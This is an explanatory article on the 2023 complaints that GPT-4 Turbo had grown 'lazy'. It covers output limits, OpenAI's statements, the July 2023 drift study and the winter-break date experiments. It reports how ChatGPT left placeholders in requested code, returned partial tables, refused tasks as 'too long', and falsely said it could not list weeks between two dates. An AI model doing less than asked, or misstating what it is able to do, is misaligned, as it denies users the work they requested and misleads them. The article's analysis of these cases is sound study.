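# The GPT-4 "laziness" complaints of late 2023

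## GPT-4 Turbo and how a chatbot's answer comes to an end

In November and December 2023, people using GPT-4 Turbo, a language model OpenAI had just released, complained that it had become lazy. When they asked for a complete program or a long list, they got only part of it, sometimes with a comment where the rest of the code should have been. OpenAI said that it had not intended this and did not know the cause. In January 2024, the company released an updated model meant to leave fewer tasks unfinished, the trade publication CIO Dive reported.

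Users came up with the word "laziness", and OpenAI adopted it in quotation marks. An answer is lazy if it leaves out work that the user asked for. The word doesn't imply that the model has a motive. Judging the complaints requires knowing what OpenAI changed in November 2023 and what makes a chatbot's answer stop.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Like other large language models, it works by predicting the next token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. The model first learned to predict the next token in documents, some from the internet and some licensed. OpenAI then adjusted it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of sample answers to push a model towards answers that people prefer. The company published almost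 nothing else about how it built GPT-4, and did not disclose the model's size or the details of its data and training. Outsiders who later wanted to know why the model stopped short therefore had little evidence besides its outputs.

Those outputs had set high expectations. GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, solved 48%. OpenAI also showed human raters unlabeled answers from both models to 5,214 user prompts, and the raters preferred GPT-4's on 70% of them.

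OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, at its first developer conference. *OpenAI DevDay* (Crouse, 2023) reported that developers could try the model that day through the API, the paid interface through which programs call a model directly, and that ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, would also run on it. Its context window, the most text a model can take into account at once, was 128,000 tokens, which OpenAI put at more than 300 pages; GPT-4 had come in versions with 8,000 and 32,000. The new model cost a third as much as GPT-4 per input token and half as much per output token, and this saving later figured in theories about why answers had got shorter. OpenAI also promised better results on tasks that need careful instruction-following. That promise seems at odds with the complaints, but the company's example was about format (always answering in XML), not about finishing the task.

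GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens but could write at most 4,096 in one answer, or roughly 3,000 words. The launch post didn't mention the output limit. OpenAI's specification page for the model, *GPT-4 Turbo*, lists both figures, but some developers discovered the limit by trial. One asked the API for up to 6,000 tokens, thinking this reasonable given the size of the context window, and posted the error message in the forum thread *Gpt-4-1106-preview Context Length?*. Another had celebrated the new window in a post, *Test new 128k window on gpt-4-1106-preview*, and then added a rueful note at the top saying that the maximum answer was now shorter than GPT-4's. In the older model, the question and answer shared the window, so a short question left room for an answer of well over 4,096 tokens.

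Customers still moved to GPT-4 Turbo quickly. By late January 2024, more than 70% of requests from GPT-4's API customers went to the new model, according to OpenAI figures reported by CIO Dive, so any fault in it affected most of that traffic.

### The snapshot, the product and the servers

When ChatGPT gave someone half an answer in December 2023, the cause could have been the model, the product around it, or the machines that ran it. The complaint that "GPT-4 got lazy" covered all three.

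A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as the November release, gpt-4-1106-preview. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, and OpenAI offers snapshots so that developers can lock one in and get consistent behaviour. But OpenAI can change which snapshot a model name refers to. In June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company switched the name o4-mini to a new snapshot, intending to improve the length of its answers, and withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had picked up more content flags.

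ChatGPT's users in 2023 had to guess which version of the model they were using. On 21 October, more than two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, one user noticed that ChatGPT now gave April 2023 as its knowledge cut-off, and suggested in the thread *GPT4 cut off date is now 2023.04?* (2023) that OpenAI had made a minor adjustment to the model. Another user still got January 2022 and suspected a hallucination. OpenAI later gave April 2023 as the cut-off for GPT-4 Turbo, so some people may have been using a version of it before the announcement.

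The product is what ChatGPT adds to the model snapshot. Much of its influence on answers comes through the system prompt, which is instructions that the operator places before the user's message. A user, sinsunsan (2023), posted a copy of the prompt on 6 December. It first identifies the model as ChatGPT, then gives its knowledge cut-off, the current date and the available tools, including one for running Python code. OpenAI can rewrite this text without changing the model, and the date updates automatically every day.

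A single line in a system prompt can directly affect how long a chatbot's answers are. WaytoAGI's *一句prompt套出所有ChatGPT 预设prompt*, a Chinese page of prompts that users got ChatGPT to reveal, includes an October 2023 copy of the prompt for ChatGPT's iOS app. That prompt instructs GPT-4 to keep most of its lines to "a sentence or two" unless the request needs reasoning or a long output. Such copies are weak evidence because a model can make mistakes when repeating its prompt. If this one is accurate, though, the same snapshot of GPT-4 was instructed to be brief on a phone but may not have had that instruction on a laptop.

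ChatGPT also limits how many messages a user can send. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Increases GPT-4 Message Cap To 50 For ChatGPT Plus Users* (2023), paying subscribers could send 25 GPT-4 messages every three hours until July 2023, when OpenAI doubled the limit. A later post written in the company's voice, in the forum thread *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, put the cap at 40 and attributed it mainly to scarce computing capacity. A cap makes short answers more annoying, because someone who has to ask three times for a whole file uses three of their 40 messages, but it does not shorten the answers themselves.

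The servers and software that run the snapshot can also affect its answers. On the day of the launch, OpenAI published *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), a guide for developers who wanted repeatable answers. Each answer from the API now came with a "system fingerprint", a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings. OpenAI expected to change the numerical configuration of its infrastructure a few times a year, and warned that the same request might then produce a different output. Settings can also change by accident. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a much later model, spent on problems at its "Extended" setting. It fixed the error on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

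Developers can partly separate these causes by using the API. Calling gpt-4-1106-preview directly gives them a known snapshot without ChatGPT's system prompt. If the short answers appear there too, ChatGPT's prompt cannot be the whole explanation, and if they disappear, the prompt is the first cause to check.

### How an answer ends

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. The servers feed the model the system prompt, the conversation and any answer so far, and the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The vocabulary includes a stop token, which the user never sees. The answer ends when the software picks that token or when the answer reaches the output limit, which can cut it off mid-sentence.

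An answer's length comes from a long series of small probabilities, which training shapes and which compound, so no separate step has to fix it in advance. Suppose a task has twenty points at which the answer might wrap up early, with a 2% chance at each. The answer then reaches the end about two times in three. If the chance at each point rises to 5%, it reaches the end only a little more than one time in three. Real models are not so uniform, but the arithmetic shows how a change too small to notice on short tasks could be obvious on long ones.

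OpenAI's guide to repeatable answers includes examples of both endings. The company asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with a limit of 200 tokens. Four answers came to a natural end after 72 to 76 tokens, while the fifth reached the limit and stopped partway through a sentence. The prompt, the model and the fingerprint were identical each time. OpenAI then repeated the test with randomness set to zero and a fixed seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, and the lengths still ranged from 72 to 113 tokens. One disappointing answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has changed, and showing a change requires many answers to the same prompt.

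Developers can check why an answer ended by reading a field defined in OpenAI's *Chat*, the reference page for this part of the API. The value is "stop" if the answer reached a natural end or a piece of text the developer had chosen as an end mark, "length" if it hit the maximum number of tokens, and "content_filter" if a filter removed material. In *Bug in API response* (2023), a developer was puzzled by a GPT-4 answer that broke off at exactly 500 tokens with the label "length", until someone pointed out that the request had set a limit of 500. In *Max_tokens not set, truncated return with "finish_reason": "stop"*, a developer who had set no limit sent in a batch of text for processing and got back about a third of it. That output was labelled "stop" even though it broke off in mid-phrase.

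A placeholder is a comment, such as "rest of implementation here", that stands in for requested code. After writing one, the model closes the code block and produces a stop token, however many of its 4,096 tokens remain. The software registers this as a normal, successful answer. A higher limit would not have prevented the placeholder, and OpenAI kept the same limit in the January 2024 snapshot, according to documentation that a user pasted into the thread *GPT 3.5 Turbo is Lazy when Generating Code*. The limit could still have mattered indirectly, if the model had learned in training to stop well short of it.

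### Doing less than the instruction asked

Suppose a programmer pastes in a Python file of sixty lines, with six short functions, and asks for the complete file back with the date format changed in every function. The answer contains this:

```python
def parse_invoice(line):
    day = datetime.strptime(line[:10], "%d/%m/%Y")
    return day, line[11:]

# ... make the same change in the remaining functions ...
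```

This is underreach, which means doing less than the instruction asked for when the system could have done all of it. The model had room, because 4,096 tokens can hold sixty lines of ordinary code several times over. It almost certainly had the ability, because it had just made the change once. The request also raised no safety concerns.

The condition about ability is the hardest to check. The best evidence that the model could have given a full answer is one from the same snapshot on another attempt. Copying out five functions with a small edit is easy for a model that can write such functions from scratch. But if the missing piece is the one difficult function in the program, the model may have left a placeholder because it could not write that function, and the output alone is not enough to tell.

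A safety refusal differs because the developer of the model wants it. Someone asks for dangerous instructions and the model declines, as OpenAI trained it to. The trouble is that underreach can borrow the same phrasing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the company sets out how it wants its models to behave, has an example in which a user asks for a list of all the weeks between 27 November 2023 and 4 May 2024. That is 23 short lines. In the answer that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model replies that it cannot generate an exhaustive list and recommends a date calculator. "Cannot" is false here, and no safety rule is in play. (The dates in the example begin in the thick of the complaints, which may or may not be an accident.)

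In another example in the *Model Spec*, the user wants every variable renamed in a file that is longer than the 1,024-token limit. OpenAI wants the model to explain the limit, deliver the first part and offer to continue. It faults the model for running out of tokens mid-message, refusing because the output would be too long, or abbreviating parts of the file for the user to fill in. Since no model could return the whole file in one message, the underreach in refusing or abbreviating is the failure to deliver the part that would fit.

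OpenAI's guidance asks for usable results over partial ones, but it also tells models to avoid repeating large parts of what the user has sent, because redundant text takes up users' time and developers' money. Someone who asks what is wrong with line 40 does not want 400 lines back, so a placeholder in that answer makes sense. Whether a placeholder amounts to underreach therefore depends on the instruction, and many instructions are no clearer than "fix this". Anyone counting lazy answers has to decide how to classify the responses to those unclear instructions.

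A placeholder at least shows the user what is missing and where. A summary that skips two chapters has no such mark, nor does a list of 31 items when the user wanted 40, so the reader has to count or already know the material to notice the omission. Placeholders are also easy to search for with a program, and they probably make up a larger share of the complaints than of the omissions. But users can still miss them if they don't look at the answer. If a coding tool saves the answer directly over the old file, it can replace five working functions with a comment, and the programmer finds out only when the program fails.

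## What users reported in 2023 and what OpenAI said

People were calling GPT-4 lazy five months before GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023. The Daily Dot's *Dawg it won’t listen* recounted that in June, someone on the r/ChatGPT forum asked, "Is GPT-4 becoming lazy? Or is it me?" One user thought OpenAI had dumbed the model down to save money. Another wrote, "Oh hey it's this post again". By November, researchers had also argued in public about whether GPT-4 had got worse and how anyone would know.

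### The dispute of July 2023

In June 2023, OpenAI employee Logan Kilpatrick wrote that the models in the company's API were static and that OpenAI would tell developers before changing them. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted that this did not cover ChatGPT, which he suspected OpenAI updated much more often.

The following month, three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). They gave the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same four tasks. GPT-4 improved slightly on visual puzzles and directly answered fewer of the 100 sensitive questions it was supposed to deflect, but it seemed to get much worse on prime numbers and programming.

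For the prime-number test, the researchers asked each snapshot whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4 also almost stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four.

For the programming test, researchers submitted the models' unedited answers to 50 easy problems on LeetCode, a site that runs each program and accepts or rejects it. LeetCode accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June.

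Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that some enthusiasts took the study as proof of what they had felt for weeks. But Zou told the magazine it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought the study showed no loss of ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, their reply in AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which a company does not repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, and companies do it regularly. It affects which capabilities the model displays for a given prompt. A model's behaviour is therefore likely to change from one version to the next while its capabilities stay much the same.

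The prime-number test had a flaw that fits this view. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic, and one that called every number composite would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor ran the test again with 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes, and none had a factor below 30, so looking at the last digit wouldn't help. The March GPT-4 almost always guessed prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. Even when the March version showed its working, it mostly didn't do the arithmetic. For 19,997, it listed the primes to check, up to 139, and then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any division.

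Formatting explained the programming result. The June GPT-4 put its programs inside triple backquotes, which chat windows use to display code and LeetCode rejects as an error. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the researchers had counted this against the model without checking whether the code inside was correct. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and found that the June snapshot passed 70% of the problems and the March snapshot 52%, so GPT-4 had got better at writing these programs. But the prompt had asked for the code only, and any software that ran the answers unedited would have broken in June.

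I think the reply is weaker on the missing step-by-step work. Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that the June version left out the steps, but thought it made no difference because the March version's steps had been empty anyway. That holds for the primes but not for another test in the later version of the paper, in which GPT-4 had to count happy numbers. (A number is happy if you reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits.) Adding an instruction to reason step by step raised the March snapshot's score from 27.0% to 83.6%, but the June snapshot's only from 32.0% to 35.2%. Chen and colleagues concluded that the June version was no longer following the instruction. If it could still have done the steps, this is underreach in a model five months older than GPT-4 Turbo.

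Narayanan and Kapoor granted that the distinction is little comfort to someone whose prompts have stopped working. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users now needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, OpenAI responded to the summer's criticism by keeping the March snapshot available until at least the summer of 2024. This let developers keep comparing the old version with the new, while people who used only the ChatGPT website mostly had to rely on memory.

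### The complaints of November and December

Many of the complaints that reached the press date from the last days of November 2023, three weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo and just after the company fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. They fall into four kinds, though a single answer from GPT-4 could prompt more than one.

Programmers complained about placeholders in ChatGPT's code. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked it that week to write the game Pong in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building apps. It returned code with placeholders and to-do notes, and more appeared after he told it to leave them out. Dobos guessed that the model was trying to fit everything into one message. He would have preferred an answer that hit the length limit, because he could have pressed a button to continue it.

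A developer in the forum thread *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy* reported that answers since the November conference had stopped at about 850 tokens, roughly a fifth of the output limit. The developer suspected a change in how OpenAI ran the model, but called this speculation. A hard cap would have cut answers off mid-sentence, though, and ending an answer neatly with a placeholder looks more like a tendency of the model.

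Other users got only the beginning of what they asked for. Matt Wensing, a startup founder, asked ChatGPT to expand a piece of code to about 50 lines. It covered a few attributes from each category "for simplicity" and told him to follow the same pattern for the rest. Wensing compared this to a database that returns only the first ten rows of a query. On 28 November, another user, Rohit Krishnan, complained that he had asked for a table and got only its first three lines.

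ChatGPT sometimes gave length as its reason for refusing a task. Krishnan's post of 28 November put this briefly as "Convert this file? Too long." In a clearer case, which MySmartPrice reported around the same time, a Reddit user wanted a CSV file (a plain-text table) with 15 entries and 8 columns. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, ChatGPT replied that "the full extraction of all products would be quite lengthy" and offered a file with one entry as a template. Even at ten tokens a cell, the table's 120 cells would have come to 1,200 tokens, less than a third of what GPT-4 Turbo could write in one answer.

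Users also complained that ChatGPT explained the work and left them to do it. Eric Hartford, a developer, posted on 28 November about asking for a streaming client in the programming language Kotlin and getting a list of steps. When Hartford asked specifically for code, the code was incomplete. The same day Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, reran some analyses he had done in July with Code Interpreter, ChatGPT's tool for running Python. According to Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting 'lazy'*, he found that GPT-4 could still identify what to do but kept telling him to do it, and what had taken one step now took many. On 12 December, *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (Griffin, 2023) described users who had asked for code, got a little information and were then told to fill in the rest.

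People also called ChatGPT "lazy" for problems that had little to do with unfinished work. Krishnan's post included a link that ChatGPT wouldn't read, possibly because of a fault in its browsing tool. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, cited a Reddit user who had the opposite problem, having asked for three or four sentences at most and got ten. Counting every post that contained the word "lazy" would therefore overstate how often ChatGPT did too little, though it might be a fair measure of how annoyed people were.

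### What a complaint can prove

The best documented case is another of Wensing's. He asked for a list of all the weeks from that day, 27 November, to 5 May 2024, which is about two dozen lines. ChatGPT answered that it could not generate an exhaustive list, offered a rough estimate and suggested a date calculator. Wensing then gave it an example of the format he wanted, and it produced the list. The second answer shows that the system could do the task, so the first was underreach. (The almost identical example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* very probably came from Wensing's post.)

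A case like this proves that the behaviour existed, but not how common it was or whether it was more common than in October, because people rarely post screenshots of complete lists. OpenAI's own request for evidence had the same bias. Will DePue, a researcher there, asked on 27 November for examples of the problem. This was a sensible way to find a fault, but it couldn't reliably measure how often the fault occurred because nobody was sending in the answers that had gone well.

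Descriptions of Wensing's request also changed as the stories spread. The Daily Dot said Wensing had asked for a list of weeks, which matches the answer it quoted. Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, said it was a list of upcoming calendar dates. Digital Trends wrote that ChatGPT had needed to know the number of weeks before it could make the list, and Business Insider wrote that Wensing had wanted the days of the week. Business Insider then tried the request itself and got both the number of weeks between 9 December and 5 May and directions for calculating it. It is hard to call that a failed replication, because counting weeks is a different task from listing them.

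Rising expectations could also lead users to complain about a model that had not changed. In July, Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, had suggested that heavy users start to notice faults they had missed before. Willison (2023) similarly thought the novelty had worn off. By November, users had also had eight months to move from small experiments to whole files, and longer tasks give a model more chances to stop early.

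Rising expectations explain a general feeling of decline better than they explain the particular complaints. Someone who has grown harder to please might find the code clumsy or the prose dull, but it's less obvious why they would start seeing comments in place of functions, or why so many people would describe the same thing in the same week. Expectations also don't easily explain Mollick's comparison, since he repeated analyses he had already done.

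In a Reddit post of 27 November titled "The New GPT-4 Isn't Lazy, We're Just Using It Wrong", a programmer also blamed users, arguing that the November model followed instructions so closely that it needed more of them. He advised building custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own standing instructions. He may be right about requests as vague as "fix this", but Dobos had explicitly told ChatGPT not to use placeholders. Another Reddit user replied that they had built about six custom GPTs with very detailed instructions, which the model still regularly ignored.

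Nearly everyone lacked a record of how ChatGPT had behaved before. Showing that a model has changed requires old answers to the same prompts and some idea of how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues had both. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. When they ran each snapshot twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance could not account for the shift. Among the people complaining in November, Mollick came closest to having this evidence, but he seems to have had one set of old results and one of new. In the four months between them, OpenAI had replaced the model and may also have changed the system prompt or the tool. His comparison suggests that something changed between July and late November, but it doesn't identify what changed or when.

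In *ChatLog* (2023), Tu and colleagues saved ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 sets of language tests at daily and monthly intervals. A similar archive of long coding requests could have settled much of the argument over GPT-4 Turbo. Such records are still needed for newer models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The same paper criticises earlier studies of drift, including Chen and colleagues', because none of them states how small a change it could have detected.

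### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's staff responded before the company did and sounded more certain of the cause. On 29 November, Owen Campbell-Moore, a product manager for the API, told a user on X, "This is a bug, we're working on it!" and said it was driving him crazy too. By 1 December, according to Matsakis, two OpenAI employees had publicly attributed at least some of the problem to a known software bug. The company did not respond to her request for comment.

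OpenAI made its public statement a week later, in a post from the ChatGPT account on X. The archived copy is timestamped 4:24 a.m. UTC on 8 December, which was the evening of 7 December in San Francisco. OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" and said it had not updated the model since 11 November. It wrote that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", that model behaviour could be unpredictable, and that it was looking into a fix. The post did not mention a bug.

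One user asked how a model could change its behaviour if nobody had changed the model. OpenAI replied, in a follow-up that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, that it did not think the model had changed itself. The company wrote that differences between models can be subtle and that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", so customers and employees may take a long time to notice.

In further posts, OpenAI explained that training a chat model is not a clean industrial process, and that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and willingness to answer. It compared the work to a craft that involves many people. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* reports that an OpenAI developer known as Roon later made the same point about GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Both accounts come from inside OpenAI. If both are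 right, though, GPT-4 Turbo could have come out of training with a tendency to stop early that nobody had chosen.

On 9 December OpenAI wrote that it tests each new model offline and in A/B tests, which give some users the new model and others the old one and compare the results. An A/B test can easily miss a fault that affects only a few kinds of request. A new model that does slightly better on 95 requests in 100 and much worse on the other five may still score higher on average. Many people asking short questions may even prefer shorter answers. This explanation of why the tests missed the fault is a guess, because OpenAI did not publish their results, but it fits the company's remark about a subset of prompts.

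Press coverage misreported the statement in two ways that still turn up. Nagpaul, writing in Fortune in February 2024, attributed the December posts to Altman, including the one about 11 November. The archived post is from the ChatGPT account and does not name an author, and The Daily Beast's *OpenAI to Investigate Users’ Claims That ChatGPT Is Getting ‘Lazier’* attributed it correctly at the time. Altman did post about laziness in February, writing that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy. The second mistake, in Blake's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT has been getting ‘lazier’*, changes the meaning of the statement. Blake took OpenAI to mean that the model had grown lazy because it had gone a month without an update, but OpenAI had offered the lack of updates as a reason to doubt that anything had changed recently.

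### How complaints could grow while the model stayed fixed

OpenAI said the model had stayed the same for four weeks, while more and more users complained that it was getting worse. Complaints could grow without a change to the model because users were comparing GPT-4 Turbo with its predecessor and needed time to notice the difference.

Suppose the new model cut short one long task in twenty, and a programmer gave it ten long tasks a week. Counting from 11 November, the first lazy answer would come, on average, after two weeks, on 25 November, and the second after four, on 9 December. The programmer might ignore the first and begin to see a pattern only with the second. I made up these rates, and others would give different dates, but a lag of several weeks before users noticed needs no special cause.

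Publicity would have added to the growth in complaints. Someone who got one odd answer in mid-November had little reason to post about it. After 28 November, they had a name for the problem and could see that many others had it too, and news stories soon followed. Zou told CFO Dive that the reports of laziness were on a par with the unintended changes he and his colleagues had found in July. Those changes were between two snapshots, so the comparison supports a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-4 but is little evidence of a decline between 11 November and 8 December.

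Some reports fit OpenAI's account badly. Hartford wrote on 28 November that the same sort of request had "worked perfect 2 weeks ago". That would be 14 November, three days after the last update. If Hartford's memory was exact and OpenAI's statement was true, the same model gave both the good answer and the bad one. That could be chance, since answers vary from one attempt to the next, and "2 weeks" may have meant only "recently". In *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy*, one user thought the behaviour went back to at least May, and maybe March, which would rule out GPT-4 Turbo as the original cause. Another had noticed it in the November snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model that OpenAI released at about the same time as GPT-4 Turbo.

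The date in the statement is also a little odd, because the API snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-1106-preview, was meant to stay fixed from its release on 6 November. If the company updated "the model" on 11 November, that was presumably the one in ChatGPT, which may not have been identical to the snapshot. A reply in the forum thread *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies* (2023) said that ChatGPT does change over time and can get worse at things people care about, while a change in an API snapshot would be a bug. Tests of gpt-4-1106-preview are therefore good evidence about the snapshot but somewhat weaker evidence about what ChatGPT users were seeing.

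OpenAI also addressed only the model in its posts and did not say whether it had changed ChatGPT's system prompt, tools or servers since 11 November. A bug in any of these could have shortened answers without a model update, which would reconcile OpenAI's statement with what Campbell-Moore had written nine days earlier. In November, Mollick had suggested that the trouble might be temporary and caused by an overloaded system or a prompt change that users couldn't see.

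The date in the system prompt had certainly changed, and by the time of OpenAI's statement it was in December. In a reply to the post, a user wondered whether a model that imitates people and is given the date might be less useful in winter.

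## The test of whether a December date shortened answers

The theory that ChatGPT had slowed down for the holidays began almost as a joke. Mike Swoopskee, a ChatGPT user, suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people do less in December and put off bigger projects until the new year, Science Times (2023) reported. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, Simon Willison pointed out that every ChatGPT query carries a hidden date. This offered a way the month could affect answers, and people started calling the theory the winter break hypothesis. Ethan Mollick, who had reported his own trouble with ChatGPT in November, called it "idle speculation" in a post that TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* reproduced. By then somebody had tested the theory, and Mollick added that it might be true.

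In ChatGPT, the date is part of the text from which the model computes each next token. If people write shorter and less careful things in December, a December date could make such answers more probable. Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote the July study of GPT-4's changing behaviour, told CIO Dive that training text from December might be less detailed than text from May. He compared this to giving a model a persona. The web contains writing about physics by professors and by schoolchildren, and a prompt that suggests a professor gets answers closer to what professors write.

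The hypothesis depends on demanding assumptions about training, though. Most code on the web isn't labelled with a month, so the model would have had to learn the pattern from other kinds of text and apply it to programming. The pattern would also have had to persist through post-training, when OpenAI adjusted the model towards answers that people preferred. Zaharia himself found the reported effect "a little surprising".

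### Lynch's experiment

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, posted a test on 11 December 2023. He used the API to send GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 954 times, asking it to code a machine-learning task without using libraries. The system prompt gave the month as May in half of the calls and December in the other half. The average length was 4,298 for the May answers and 4,086 for the December answers, according to the copy of the post that Willison kept. Lynch reported a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ from a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the gap that random variation would produce. If the month made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in four million experiments.

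Lynch's post gave no unit for the average lengths, but they were in characters, as Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* correctly states. Saleem's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* gives them in tokens, which cannot be right because the May average is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's output limit of 4,096 tokens. The cost of the test, which the Ximalaya page puts at about $28, is also consistent with characters. At GPT-4 Turbo's price of three cents per thousand output tokens, $28 buys a little under 1,000 tokens for each of the 954 answers, which works out to just over four characters per token. Answers of more than 4,000 tokens would have cost about $120.

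The typical answer used about a quarter of the output limit. The December answers were 212 characters, or 5%, shorter, which is perhaps half a dozen lines of code.

### Arawjo's replications

Lynch asked whether others could reproduce the result. Ximalaya Technology Team describes an attempt by an unnamed user who collected 80 answers for each month with ChainForge, a prompt-testing tool. The p-value was about 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The user was very probably Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. He began a post on 12 December by saying that he "still" couldn't reproduce the effect at N=240.

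Arawjo also thought he knew why. A Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether data could plausibly have come from a normal distribution (the bell curve), showed that the answer lengths did not follow one. He concluded that a t-test was not valid for comparing the averages, and that ChatGPT had no "seasonal affective disorder". Van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, added that Arawjo had run a test suited to such data and again found no difference. TechRadar mentioned one successful reproduction but did not say whose it was.

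The objection that the individual lengths don't follow a bell curve is weak, because a t-test doesn't require them to. It requires that Lynch's averages would form a bell curve if he repeated the experiment many times. For large samples, the central limit theorem makes this approximately true unless a few enormous values dominate the average, and the output limit prevents such values.

Little of the problem remains at these sample sizes. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and averaging divides it by the square root of the sample size. If answer lengths had a skewness of 2, which is very lopsided, the average of 80 answers would have a skewness of about 0.22, and the average of 477 about 0.09. Even that mostly disappears when Lynch subtracts one average from the other, because lengths in both months are likely to be lopsided in the same direction. A Shapiro-Wilk test on a few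 hundred answers, however, will detect departures from the bell curve that are far too small to distort the result of a t-test.

The failure to reproduce the result is a more serious objection, but its strength depends on whether Arawjo collected enough answers to detect a real effect.

### How many answers a replication needed

Lynch's figures are enough to estimate how much the answers varied in length. With 477 answers a month, his p-value corresponds to a gap about 5.2 times its standard error (the typical error in a gap estimated from samples of that size). The gap was 212 characters, so the standard error was about 41. Dividing that by √(2/477) gives a standard deviation of about 630 characters for individual answers (their typical distance from the average). The gap is a third of that, so the lengths for the two months overlapped heavily, and nobody could have reliably guessed the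 month from the length of a single answer.

With 80 answers a month, the standard error rises to about 100 characters, so a replication needs a gap of nearly 200 to get a p-value below 0.05. If the true gap is 212, that happens only slightly more than half the time. With 240 answers a month, a gap of about 113 is enough, and a replication will nearly always find one. The table gives the chance of success at each sample size, both for Lynch's gap and for one half as large, since a striking result posted online may well overstate the real effect.

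| Answers per month | Chance of detecting a gap of 212 characters | Chance of detecting a gap of 106 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56% | 18% |
| 120 | 74% | 25% |
| 240 | about 95% | 45% |
| 477 | over 99% | 74% |

The row for 120 is there because "N=240" is ambiguous. Arawjo was replying to Lynch, who had used N for the number of answers per month, so Arawjo probably meant the same. But he may have meant the total, which would make it 120 per month.

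The attempt with 80 answers a month is very little evidence against Lynch's result, and may even support it. If the answers varied in length about as much as Lynch's did, a p-value of 0.089 means a gap of about 170 characters between the two months. Ximalaya Technology Team did not report which month's answers were shorter. If December's were, the "failed" replication found four-fifths of Lynch's gap, and such a result is about four times as likely if his gap is real than if there is none. If May's were, the attempt is strong evidence against him.

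Arawjo's larger attempt is stronger evidence against an effect. If he had 240 answers for each month, he had about a 5% chance of missing a gap the size of Lynch's, and a 95% chance of finding nothing if there was no gap. His result therefore favours no effect by nineteen to one. If 240 was the total, the odds fall to less than four to one. They also fall if the true gap was smaller than Lynch's, because Arawjo would then have missed it more often than not. He may also have added new answers to those from his first attempt, in which case the two attempts are not independent and their odds can't simply be multiplied.

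### How Lynch and Arawjo could both be right

Zaharia told CIO Dive that the difference was small enough that it "could well just be due to chance". If he meant random variation among answers, Lynch's p-value makes that very hard to believe, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about once in four million tries. The two experiments more likely differed in some way that neither post identified.

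Ximalaya Technology Team's possible explanations include the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, and whether length was counted in characters or tokens. The exact wording of the system prompts and the order of the calls could matter too. If Lynch ran all the May calls before the December ones, a change on OpenAI's servers in between would look like an effect of the date. Alternating the months would have prevented this, but Lynch's post doesn't give the order of the calls.

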